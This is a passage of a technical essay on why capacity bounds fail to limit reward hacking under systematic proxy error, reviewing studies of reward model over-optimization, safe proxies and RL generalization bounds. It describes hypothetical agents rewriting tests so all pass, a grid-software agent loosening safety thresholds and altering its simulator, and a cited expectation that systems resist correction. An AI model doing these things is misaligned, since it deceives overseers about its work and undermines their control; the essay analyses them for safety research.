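Every capacity bound on the proxy gap assumes that the proxy is an average over samples and that, for any option fixed in advance, the proxy's expected value equals the option's true value. The employment agency's trial satisfies these assumptions if the agency cares about first-year earnings, but not if it cares whether people are still in work ten years later.

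Write $M(h)$ for the score that option $h$ would get with unlimited data. The proxy gap then has two parts:

$$M_S(h) - G(h) \;=\; \underbrace{M_S(h) - M(h)}_{\text{sampling error}} \;+\; \underbrace{M(h) - G(h)}_{\text{systematic error}}.$$

The symmetrization proof starts by replacing $G(h)$ with the average score on an imaginary second sample. That average is really $M(h)$, so the proof limits only the first part. With systematic error, the guarantee for every option in the class becomes

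$$G(h) \;\ge\; M_S(h) - 2R - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} - B, \qquad B = \sup_{h}\,\big(M(h) - G(h)\big).$$

For a class with finite VC dimension, the second and third terms shrink to zero as the sample grows, but $B$ stays the same. The agency can't estimate $B$ from its trial, because every record has the same fault.

More data can even do harm. Suppose average first-year earnings are £21,000 with the programme and £19,000 without it, but the programme steers people into jobs with little chance of advancement and lowers their earnings for the rest of the decade. If the agency compares only the two blanket rules in a trial of 1,000 people, sampling error leads it to reject the programme about one time in twenty. With a million participants, it would adopt the programme almost every time.

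Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models with human feedback, distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization. A model that overfits does well on its training data and worse on new data, but both scores measure the same task. A model that over-optimizes does get better at the proxy, but the proxy was not quite the right measure to begin with.

### Two policies are enough

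Suppose a coding agent can follow one of two policies. The honest policy fixes 60% of the bugs it receives, and the test suite passes exactly those fixes, so the policy scores 0.6 and is worth 0.6. The exploit policy fixes nothing and rewrites the tests so that everything passes, so it scores 1 and is worth 0.

Two policies can produce at most two patterns of behaviour, and shattering two inputs would take four, so the VC dimension of this class is at most 1. With 10,000 test runs, Massart's lemma limits the Rademacher complexity of the scores to 0.012. Anyone who applied the original bound would conclude with 95% confidence that the exploit is worth at least 0.96. Its true value is 0, which makes its gap 1 and its regret 0.6. Adding the exploit to a class that contained only the honest policy therefore lowers the true value of the highest-scoring policy from 0.6 to 0.

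The class of all programs up to a million lines long has enormous capacity. But if the proxy measures exactly what the designer wants, every program in the class has a gap of 0, and a thorough search finds the best one. So when errors are systematic, capacity does not determine the gap, which can be as large as possible even for a small class.

### Are systematic errors scattered at random?

Class size would still predict the gap if systematic errors fell on options as if at random. Suppose each option's systematic error is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, unrelated to the option's true value. The expected gap of the best-scoring of $N$ options is then at most $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$, just as for sampling errors. The difference is that $s$ doesn't shrink as data accumulate. If $s = 0.1$, the largest error averages 0.25 among 100 options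 and 0.49 among a million, however many records the designer collects. (With heavier tails, it grows faster.)

There are two reasons to take this assumption seriously. First, some errors come from many small, unrelated causes, such as which examples a reward model happened to see. Second, a designer who doesn't know which options the proxy overrates may have no better starting point than to treat them all alike. On that view, the randomness represents the designer's ignorance, and a larger class is more worrying because it contains more options that the proxy might overrate.

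The argument against using capacity to measure optimization power is that real errors tend to follow patterns. If a reward model overrates long answers, a thousand long answers share a single error, and adding a thousand more hardly changes the largest gap between proxy and true reward. A single new option can change that gap completely if it is the first that can edit the tests. Wahi describes a production system in which one prompt revision gave a language model the vocabulary that an automated judge rewarded. The judge's pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model identified defects no more precisely than before.

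Errors also tend to be larger in unfamiliar situations. Designers usually check a proxy against the behaviour of some existing policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that this check does not constrain the proxy in situations that policy never reaches. Two classes of equal size can therefore have very different gaps if only one stays within familiar situations.

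### Five outputs and two proxies

Wahi's example with five possible outputs has no sampling error, so we can trace systematic error exactly. One proxy has a rare flaw, overrating outputs d and e, which the base model seldom produces, while the other has a common flaw, overrating a, the base model's most frequent output.

| Output | Base probability | True value | Rare-flaw proxy | Common-flaw proxy |
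|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

To work out what best-of-n returns, we put the outputs in order of proxy score and add up their base probabilities. Under the rare-flaw proxy, the running totals are 0.5, 0.8, 0.96, 0.995 and 1. The winner is output c or worse only if all $n$ samples are, which has probability $0.96^n$, and the same goes for the other totals. Weighting the true values accordingly gives an average of

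$$0.1 + 0.3(0.995)^n + 0.5(0.96)^n - 0.4(0.8)^n - 0.5(0.5)^n.$$

The last two terms describe the benefit of the search, which soon stops returning a and b. The second and third describe the harm, as d and e crowd out c. The harm takes longer to appear because d and e are rare. The same calculation for the common-flaw proxy gives

$$0.9(0.5)^n - 0.4(0.34)^n - 0.1(0.04)^n - 0.3(0.005)^n.$$

| Samples | Rare flaw: score | Rare flaw: true value | Common flaw: score | Common flaw: true value |
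|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |

The outputs, the base model and the number of samples are the same for both proxies, so any measure computed only from these has the same value for both.

A check on ordinary outputs would distinguish the two proxies, but it would give false reassurance about the rare-flaw one. Across the base model's outputs, the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.93 for the rare-flaw proxy and −0.43 for the common-flaw proxy. A designer who ran this check would discard the common-flaw proxy and keep the rare-flaw one, which works very well for 8 samples but terribly for 1,000.

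### What a correlation can guarantee

Liu and colleagues show how far a correlation of this kind can be trusted. They look for the worst true value function that is consistent with the correlation. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true value under a reference policy, here the base model. Rescale the proxy so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy, and let $m$ be the new policy's average score on this scale. Let $\chi^2$ be the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's behaviour from the reference, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true value under the reference. Then

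$$\text{gain in true value} \;\ge\; \sigma\left[\,r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}\,\right].$$

True value has a part that follows the proxy and a part unrelated to it. The first term is the gain from the part that follows. The second term is the most a policy at this distance could lose on the unrelated part, if all its movement went in the worst direction.

Applied to the rare-flaw proxy, the bound is surprisingly accurate.

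| Samples | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 64 | 0.015 | 0.046 |
| 100 | −0.13 | −0.02 |

The formula depends on how good the proxy is on familiar behaviour and how far the new policy moves from that behaviour, not on class size, so it gives the kind of guarantee needed when the error is systematic. Using it requires knowing $r$, and measuring $r$ requires true values for at least a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. If the new policy does anything that the reference policy never does, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing.

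### The two classes behind a learned reward model

Language-model training involves two searches over different classes. The first fits a reward model to human judgments, usually choices between pairs of answers. Its class is the set of scoring functions the reward model can represent. The second is for a policy, or a single answer, that scores highly under the fitted reward model.

A richer class of scoring functions can represent human judgments more closely, which reduces *approximation error*, but it can also fit chance patterns in a limited set of comparisons, which increases *estimation error*. Lambert lists both errors, along with errors in training the policy, as possible causes of over-optimization, and says it is an open question which of these produce the failures people observe.

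The second search looks for a policy while the reward model stays fixed. A richer policy class contains better answers, but it also contains more answers that the reward model overrates, and it can't correct the reward model's errors. Extra capacity in the reward model, by contrast, may remove errors that the policy could exploit.

Whether an error is systematic also depends on the search. An error that the reward model learned from a small set of comparisons is sampling error in the first search, and more human judgments would reduce it. The same error is systematic in the second search, because the reward model will mis-score answers in the same way however many the policy generates.

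Capacity bounds for the first search guarantee a small error only on average, over answers like those that people judged. Best-of-$n$ can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely, so the gap after selection is at most $n$ times the average size of the error. The rare-flaw proxy is off by 0.054 on average, which gives a limit of 0.43 for 8 samples, although the actual gap is 0.10. For 64 samples, the limit exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

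*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested a way to deal with this problem. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, generated up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. The questions came from three sets with known answers: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning puzzles).

To address this, they penalize unfamiliar answers. They trained a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. When the predictor's error is large, the answer is probably unlike anything it trained on, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples and at 512 samples.

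| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, the best method was to ignore the reward model and pick the answer that looked most familiar to the predictor, even though the predictor was trained only on GSM8K.

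These results suggest that the reward model's errors are not just random scatter. Errors unrelated to correctness can't push accuracy below that of a single unselected answer. The reward model must therefore have tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones, unless the language model gets fewer than 2% of the BigBench-Hard questions right in one attempt, which seems unlikely. Yu and colleagues found that their reward model gave higher scores to long, detailed answers whether or not they were right, which would explain this. For one question, it ranked a wordy wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved that answer to 996th. For another, it ranked a short correct answer 976th, and the penalty moved it to first.

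Yu and colleagues also tried predictors of different sizes. The larger ones reproduced the reward model's representations more accurately, with an error of 0.127 against 0.24 to 0.28 for the smaller ones. But the added capacity made this safeguard worse. Accuracy at 512 samples was 78% to 80% with the larger predictors and 81% to 82% with the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues think the larger predictors had become good at reproducing unfamiliar answers too, so their errors no longer distinguished those answers from familiar ones.

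They prove that when an answer's true value is a linear function of its features, the penalty's advantage over plain best-of-n grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$. They describe the theorem's conditions as necessarily somewhat strong.

### How much must a safe proxy contain?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study systematic error by asking how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy must carry before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. Their proxies are *consequentialist*, meaning they score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

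The running example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy score depends on how many power cuts occur and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes improve the score but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

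The theorem compares two baselines. One is the value of the best policy that uses no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but fairly harmless. The other is the value when an agent with full knowledge of the environment maximizes a score unrelated to those preferences. Marklund and colleagues expect the second value to be much lower, since the agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

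An outcome's *attainability* is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over the environments that the designer considers possible. Let $p$ be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Let $q$ be the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of the value that it yields. If the agent's expected true value is at least $V^\dagger$, then the information that the proxy carries about the designer's preferences is at least

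$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right]\ \text{bits}.$$

The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and one that lands heads with probability $q$. It measures how much information the designer has to convey to make one choice safe. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to include alternatives in case the first safe outcome is unreachable.

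A toy case that Marklund and colleagues work through explains why the two factors multiply.

1. Each outcome is safe (worth 1) with a small probability $q$, and otherwise worth 0.
2. Each outcome gets a random label from 1 to $L$. One label comes up at random, and only the outcomes with that label are attainable.
3. The designer has to write the proxy without knowing which label will come up. The agent then picks the highest-scoring outcome with that label.

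The proxy therefore fixes $L$ choices in advance, one for each label. An arbitrary choice would be safe with probability $q$, and the choices must be safe with probability $V^\dagger$ on average. Raising the probability for one choice from $q$ to $V^\dagger$ takes at least the number of bits in the brackets. The outcomes under different labels have unrelated values, so the information the designer gives about one label doesn't help with another, and the minimum total is $L$ times that number. Here $p = 1/L$.

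Suppose the threshold is 0.5, $q$ is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million. The brackets come to 2.33 bits, so the proxy must carry about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so a designer who could communicate only through such choices would have to make at least 2.3 million of them. That is a lot of work but far from impossible, and designers can also draw on the large amount that people have written about what they want.

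Marklund and colleagues give much larger figures. They suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent, with all its prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of such outcomes. For the bracketed expression to equal one terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, $\log_2(1/q)$ must be about 16 trillion. Even if $q$ were $10^{-100}$, the bracketed expression would equal only 165 bits, and the total for an attainability of one in a million would be about 21 megabytes.

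The terabytes are the amount of data needed to describe one outcome completely, whereas the theorem counts only the bits needed to pick out a safe one. These amounts are about the same only if nearly every detail of the logs has to be right for the outcome to be safe. Most details in a day's grid data could surely be different without making anyone worse off.

The size of the policy class affects the bound only through attainability. If the other quantities stay the same, adding policies can only make outcomes more attainable, which lowers the information required. A more capable agent can more often reach an outcome the designer has approved. The danger in this model comes from the agent's knowledge of the environment combined with a proxy that contains too little information, and the number of policies doesn't measure either of these.

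### What if outcomes resemble one another?

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a designer who learns that one outcome is terrible learns nothing about another that differs from it by a single line in a log. The agency is in the same position when it allows every possible rule and no two people belong to the same group, because it has to learn each case separately and cannot generalize. In terms of capacity, the assumption places no restriction on the designer's preferences. Real preferences are complicated, but a person who objects to one blackout will object to most others.

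Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer a partial reply. They consider outcomes that fall into known groups, or *cells*, where all outcomes in a cell have the same value and the values of different cells are independent. They prove that the same bound holds in this case if the attainability of single outcomes is replaced by the attainability of cells. They then argue that this replacement may not change the number much. If the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same circumstances, a cell is no more attainable than any one of its members, and the factor of millions or billions remains.

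The whole argument depends on that last condition. Suppose instead that each outcome in a cell has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others, and that the threshold and $q$ are unchanged.

| Outcomes in each cell | Attainability of a cell | Information required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 2.3 million bits |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 2,300 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 bits |

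Neither extreme is realistic, but broad cells seem closer to the second. If a fault rules out one way of supplying power, there is usually another that people would like just as much. The bound also depends on the *most* attainable cell. In almost any environment, the agent could probably stop and leave the grid to its human operators. If people value all the resulting outcomes about equally, that cell alone brings the requirement down to around 2.3 bits.

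The theorem gives only the minimum information a safe proxy needs, so a low bound doesn't make a proxy safe. A proxy can contain gigabytes of information about people's preferences and still omit the one fact that the agent exploits. The theorem shows that a safe proxy needs a lot of information if preferences have no structure. The argument that catastrophe would happen in practice therefore depends on how much structure preferences have and whether the proxy captures it.

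### A little optimization

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent can benefit from a proxy that carries almost no information, as long as it doesn't optimize too hard. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from $P_0$, which chooses at random among the best uninformed policies, and picks the distribution $P$ over policies that maximizes

$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy score under } P) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

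A higher $\lambda$ means more optimization pressure. For any amount of information, however small, some proxy carrying no more than that amount lets the agent do better than the best uninformed policy at some $\lambda$ above zero. This requires only that the policies the agent starts from sometimes differ in true value.

The proof builds a suitable proxy by multiplying true value by a small number $\eta$ and adding independent Gaussian noise to each outcome's score. As $\lambda$ increases from zero, expected true value at first rises at a rate of $\eta$ times the variance of true value among the starting policies. This is the random-scatter assumption again, since the proxy's errors are independent of the outcomes' true value. The theorem establishes that such a proxy exists, but a designer may well have a different one.

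In general, the initial rate is the covariance between proxy and true value under the starting distribution. In the five-output example, it is 0.10 for the rare-flaw proxy and −0.03 for the common-flaw one, so optimizing the first a little increases true value, while optimizing the second even slightly reduces it. The law therefore holds for a proxy that correlates positively with true value on familiar behaviour. Designers can check for that correlation, but the law doesn't specify where to stop optimizing.

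### Can a general limit on optimization work?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know where to stop optimizing, and that this is a reason to limit optimization in general. It starts from the standard account, in which a trained model falls short of its objective because of approximation error, estimation error and *optimization error*, the failure of training to find the best model in the class. Misspecification is a further source of error, because the objective is only a proxy for what the developer wants.

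Maier and colleagues then turn to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results, in which the effect of hard optimization depends on how often the difference between proxy and goal takes extreme values. To know how often this happens, a developer would need a mathematical description of the goal, and with that description they wouldn't need a proxy. In a general-purpose system, the difference can grow in any respect that the proxy leaves out. Maier and colleagues therefore consider it plausible that optimization eventually does harm by default. They expect the harm to be a loss of control, because a system that keeps itself running and resists correction can score well on almost any objective. They propose either stopping training early or restricting the model's representational capacity.

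Their point about ignorance is good, but it weakens the remedy as well as the alternative. Developers who can't locate the turning point in advance can't choose a limit that is sure to fall short of it. The right limit is 8 samples for the rare-flaw proxy and a single sample for the common-flaw one. Developers can do better if they can check an independent measure of true value as they optimize. Yu and colleagues could see accuracy peak and decline because their questions had known answers, but no such answers exist for many of the goals that concern Maier and colleagues.

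Restricting capacity raises approximation error, which is one of the failures Maier and colleagues list, and whether it protects against exploits depends on which options remain. Wahi compares two classes of distributions over the five outputs. The larger class contains every distribution. The smaller has a single adjustable number, which shifts a limited amount of probability towards output e or output a. The restriction helps under the rare-flaw proxy, where the best-scoring member of the small class has a true value of 0.60, while strong optimization over the large class ends at 0.40. Under the common-flaw proxy, the best-scoring member of the small class has a true value of only 0.04, compared with 0.31 for the unoptimized base model, because moving towards output a is one of the few changes the small class allows.

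## Are the bounds tight enough to use on large AI systems?

When a proxy's errors come only from sampling, a developer could in principle use a capacity bound to decide how far to trust a trained model's score. The easiest bound to compute needs only the number of adjustable parameters. If a computer stores each of $P$ parameters in 16 bits, it can represent at most $2^{16P}$ different policies. Suppose the model earns a reward between 0 and 1 on each of $n$ prompts, the questions or tasks it has to answer. Each policy's average reward then satisfies the condition for the finite-class bound with $s = 1/(2\sqrt n)$, so

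$$\mathbb{E}[\text{proxy gap}] \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{16P\ln 2}{2n}}.$$

The table gives the result for 10,000 prompts.

| Adjustable parameters | Bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 |
| 1 million | 23.5 |
| 4 billion | 1,490 |

The gap can't exceed 1, so the last two figures contain no information. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 555 prompts per parameter, or 2.2 trillion prompts for a model with four billion parameters.

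This calculation counts every parameter setting as a separate option, although many produce almost the same behaviour. Rademacher complexity discounts these near-duplicates, so it might give a much smaller figure.

### Why the classical measures failed for neural networks

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors trained standard image classifiers on photographs with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned these labels almost perfectly. A class that can match random labels has a Rademacher complexity near its maximum, so the bound allows any gap between accuracy on the training photographs and accuracy on new ones. Yet the same networks classified new photographs well when trained on correct labels.

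One response is to count only the networks that training tends to produce from real data. Nagarajan and Kolter argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that even this can fail. In one of their examples, a network has to tell apart points on two high-dimensional spheres that share a centre but differ slightly in size.

1. Train the network on a sample $S$. It then classifies nearly all new points correctly.
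2. Move every training point to the other sphere, straight inwards or outwards, and change its label to match. The new sample $S'$ was exactly as likely to occur as $S$.
3. Test the network on $S'$. It gets nearly every point wrong.

A uniform convergence bound has to hold on almost all samples, for every network that training is likely to return. This includes this network on $S'$, where its measured accuracy is near 0 and its true accuracy is near 1. Any such bound on the gap between the two must therefore be close to 1.

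The measured score in this example is too low, whereas Goodhart arguments concern scores that are too high, so a guarantee that limits only overestimates might still hold. Rademacher complexity can't provide one, because twice the complexity limits the average error in both directions. The complexity in this example must therefore be at least about one half.

Later researchers have mostly accepted this verdict on the classical measures. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) reviews the field and reports that bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or the size of the weights are usually uninformative for modern networks. Bounds based on how briefly a trained network can be described have done better, including for language model pre-training.

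### A guarantee for an update smaller than a kilobyte

Zhu, Alur and Kang extend the description-length approach to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In this method, a program checks each answer a language model writes, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running tests, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

The starting point is Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. The bound counts only the *update*, the change that training makes to this base model. It leaves out the base model's own parameters because that model is supposed to be fixed before anyone draws the prompts. The method produces a short update in three stages.

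1. They train a *teacher* by reinforcement learning. The training adjusts a low-rank adapter, a compact set of corrections to the model's weights, which is still far too large for a useful bound.
2. They train a *student* to imitate the teacher. The student starts from the same base model but can adjust only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in all. Each number scales a correction that anyone can reconstruct from the base model and a random seed. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its probability for each word or word fragment towards the teacher's.
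3. They round each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five levels and use a code that gives common levels shorter descriptions.

The final updates take between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, so each fits in a kilobyte. On average, they are 14,796 times smaller than the teachers' updates.

The student's average score on the training prompts can be misleading because the student may find those prompts unusually easy or may happen to write unusually good answers to them. Zhu and colleagues bound these two errors separately by treating the random numbers used to generate an answer as an input that doesn't depend on the policy, much as Ng and Jordan did with their scenarios. Once the random numbers are fixed, each policy gives only one answer to each prompt.

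Zhu and colleagues then need a guarantee that covers every possible update at once. In the usual argument for $N$ options, the guarantee for each one may fail with probability $\delta/N$, which produces the $\ln N$ term. They instead divide $\delta$ unequally, giving an update with an $L$-bit description a share of about $2^{-L}$. This is the probability that a series of coin flips begins with that description. If no complete description is the beginning of another, the flips can begin with at most one of them, so the shares add up to at most 1. An update with a short description therefore gets a large share and a small penalty, however many long updates the class contains. The penalty on small plans in DESPOT works in a similar way.

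With $n$ prompts, $k$ answers to each and rewards between 0 and 1, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every update $h$ satisfies

$$G(h) \;\ge\; M_S(h) - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\right)\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + 2\ln L + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The 1 in the first bracket accounts for variation over prompts, and the $1/\sqrt k$ accounts for variation over answers. The term $2\ln L$ accounts for marking where a description ends. If every update took 16 bits per parameter, $L\ln 2$ would equal $16P\ln 2$, and the main term would be the same as in the simple counting bound.

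With 64 answers per prompt, variation over answers increases the deduction by only an eighth. Zhu and colleagues also saved computation by scoring 4,096 randomly chosen prompts instead of the full set, which adds another 2.2 percentage points to the deduction. The table lists the total deductions from their formula at 95% confidence.

| Task | Prompts | Length of update | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
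| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

These deductions agree with the 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report. After the deduction, the guaranteed accuracy is still 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, so the guarantee is informative in all four areas.

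They also bounded the reward used in training on database queries, which is 1 for a correct result, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed query. They report a guarantee of 0.56, compared with averages of 0.64 for the student and 0.04 for the base model. The deduction should double because this reward has twice the range, which would put the guarantee nearer 0.52, still a large improvement on the base model.

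The guarantee covers the student, which keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The teacher's update is 14,796 times as long, which would make the deduction for mathematics about 10.5, too large to guarantee anything on a scale that stops at 1. When Zhu and colleagues skipped the middle stage and trained the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning, the guarantee fell by 15 points on average. Even the smallest ordinary adapter on the same base model gave no useful guarantee at any level of rounding.

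The teacher searched a much larger class than the bound accounts for. The bound still applies, because its guarantee holds for every short update, however it was found. But the deduction then measures the description length of the result, and a developer could search much harder for an equally short update without changing the deduction.

### Would an ordinary test do better?

The deductions of 6 to 11 points allow for a gap between accuracy on prompts used in training and accuracy on new prompts from the same source. Zhu and colleagues don't report these accuracies separately, so the deductions can't be checked against the actual gap.

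The real gap may well be smaller. Each stage of training ran for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so the teacher and student together trained on at most 25,600 prompts. That is under 6% of the mathematics set and about 1% of the database set. Nearly all the prompts used to score the student were therefore new to it, so its score was already close to an ordinary test result.

The unused prompts are also the main reason the bound is tight. If the formula for mathematics counted only 25,600 prompts, the deduction (excluding the 2.2 points for scoring a subset) would rise from 8.6 to 36 points.

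A developer with so many spare prompts could instead set aside 4,096 of them before training and test the student on those, as the agency could with its trial records. The length of the update then wouldn't matter. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for this case and use it when testing each student on the other three subjects. For new prompts from the same subject, the formula gives a deduction of 2.4 points. It would work equally well for the teacher, the more accurate model, for which the capacity bound gives no information.

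Both methods bound the difference between the reward on one set of prompts and the expected reward *from the same verifier* on new prompts from the same source. Neither covers errors in the verifier itself. Cao (2025) states the same restriction for human feedback in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, where a bound on the observable loss becomes a bound on the true risk only if the two losses and their data match.

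The base model may also have been trained on the prompts, because Zhu and colleagues built their prompt sets from public collections. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes an earlier Qwen model's sudden gains on MATH-500, a public set of mathematics problems, to answers in the model's pre-training data. If Qwen3.5-4B had learned some of the answers to Zhu and colleagues' prompts, it wasn't independent of the prompts, and the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to unpublished problems. Prompts written after the model's release would avoid this dependence.

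### Training a policy on random rewards

Researchers could in principle estimate the Rademacher complexity of a policy class by experiment, as the agency could by matching its rules to simulated coin flips. Choose $n$ prompts that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and flip a coin once for each. Then train the model to answer correctly where the coin came up heads and incorrectly where it came up tails. The score to record is

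$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the verifier's reward on prompt $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails. A model that ignores the coins scores about 0. A model that has learned them all by heart scores about 0.5, and the bound on the gap, twice the complexity, is then 1.

Training may not find the best-matching policy, so the recorded score may underestimate the complexity. A score near 0.5 would show that the bound is useless for this class and number of prompts, but a score near 0 would show only that this training method fits little noise.

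The result of each coin flip also has to stay the same throughout training. If the reward is a new coin flip each time the model answers, every policy has the same expected reward and there is nothing to memorize.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) ran a test of roughly this kind on small networks in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. In Cartpole, where a policy balances a pole on a moving cart, they divided the possible states into three regions. For each starting position, they drew one random number between −1 and 1 per region and multiplied the reward in that region by it. They concluded that the network could learn the random rewards for one starting position but not for 100.

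That evidence is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues scored the Cartpole policies on the original reward, and keeping the pole up can earn both kinds. They ran a more direct test with handwritten digits. They randomized the labels, then trained a policy to move a small window over a hidden image and name its label. The policy eventually learned the labels of all 10,000 training images, but only after they gave it a larger network. The score therefore rose with the size of the network, as a measure of capacity should.

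The closest recent experiment on a language model is in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by Zhu and Kang (2026), who both worked on the 2026 bound. They assigned each mathematics problem a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its "correct" answer and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to produce these answers. The assignments stayed fixed, so the model could have memorized them. But the main results measure accuracy on real problems, which fell 6.7% to 27.8% below the base model's, rather than the share of random answers the model learned.

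Even that share would be hard to interpret. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model tries, and the model tried 16 answers to each problem at a time. If it spread its guesses evenly over the thousand numbers, about 1.6% of these sets of 16 would include the right one, and a model that strongly favored another answer would find it far less often. A low share could therefore reflect a failure to find the rewards, which is the difficulty that spanning capacity measures, even if the network had enough room to store the answers. The coin-flip design avoids most of this problem because it uses prompts that the model already sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

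Other experiments use wrong labels that aren't random. In a second test, Zhu and Kang used the model's own incorrect answers as labels, and its average reward in training was 149% higher than with correct labels. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced up to 90% of the labels on 2,048 mathematics problems with the model's most frequent wrong answer, and the training reward of a Llama model hardly changed. In both cases the model already tended to give the answers it was rewarded for, so it could earn a high reward with much less memorizing than random labels would require.

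Rahman and colleagues provide better evidence on memorization. They trained models on only eight correctly labelled problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 302. But Llama gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, while Qwen gained 29.7. Many of Llama's correct answers also came after reasoning that didn't support them. When Rahman and colleagues further trained the base version of the same Llama network on mathematical text and worked reasoning, it learned more slowly and did better on new problems. The further training didn't change the number of parameters, so parameter count can't explain the difference.

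Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on the starting weights in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, which uses random rewards to study what models can already do. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B from slightly different points in its training, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the earlier version had written the answers, its accuracy on new arithmetic problems rose from 2.5% to at most 9.5%, while the later version's rose from 13.5% to as much as 80%. The average gains were only 0.6 and 4.5 points, respectively. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) proposes that random rewards can reinforce correct answers that a model already gives often, and that their effect therefore depends on the base model and the choice of prompts.

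A rise in accuracy on new problems doesn't measure how well a policy fits noise. But each stored answer in this experiment kept its random reward, so researchers could use the same design to measure that fit by recording how much more likely the rewarded answers became than the unrewarded ones. As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained a large language model on fixed random rewards and reported its fit to them as a measure of capacity.

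### Comparing classes and reusing a test

A developer who only wants to use capacity to choose between a smaller and a larger class can already do so for very short updates. Zhu and colleagues do something similar when they choose how finely to round the student's numbers. They compute the guarantee for ten different numbers of rounding levels and keep the best, which requires 4 extra bits.

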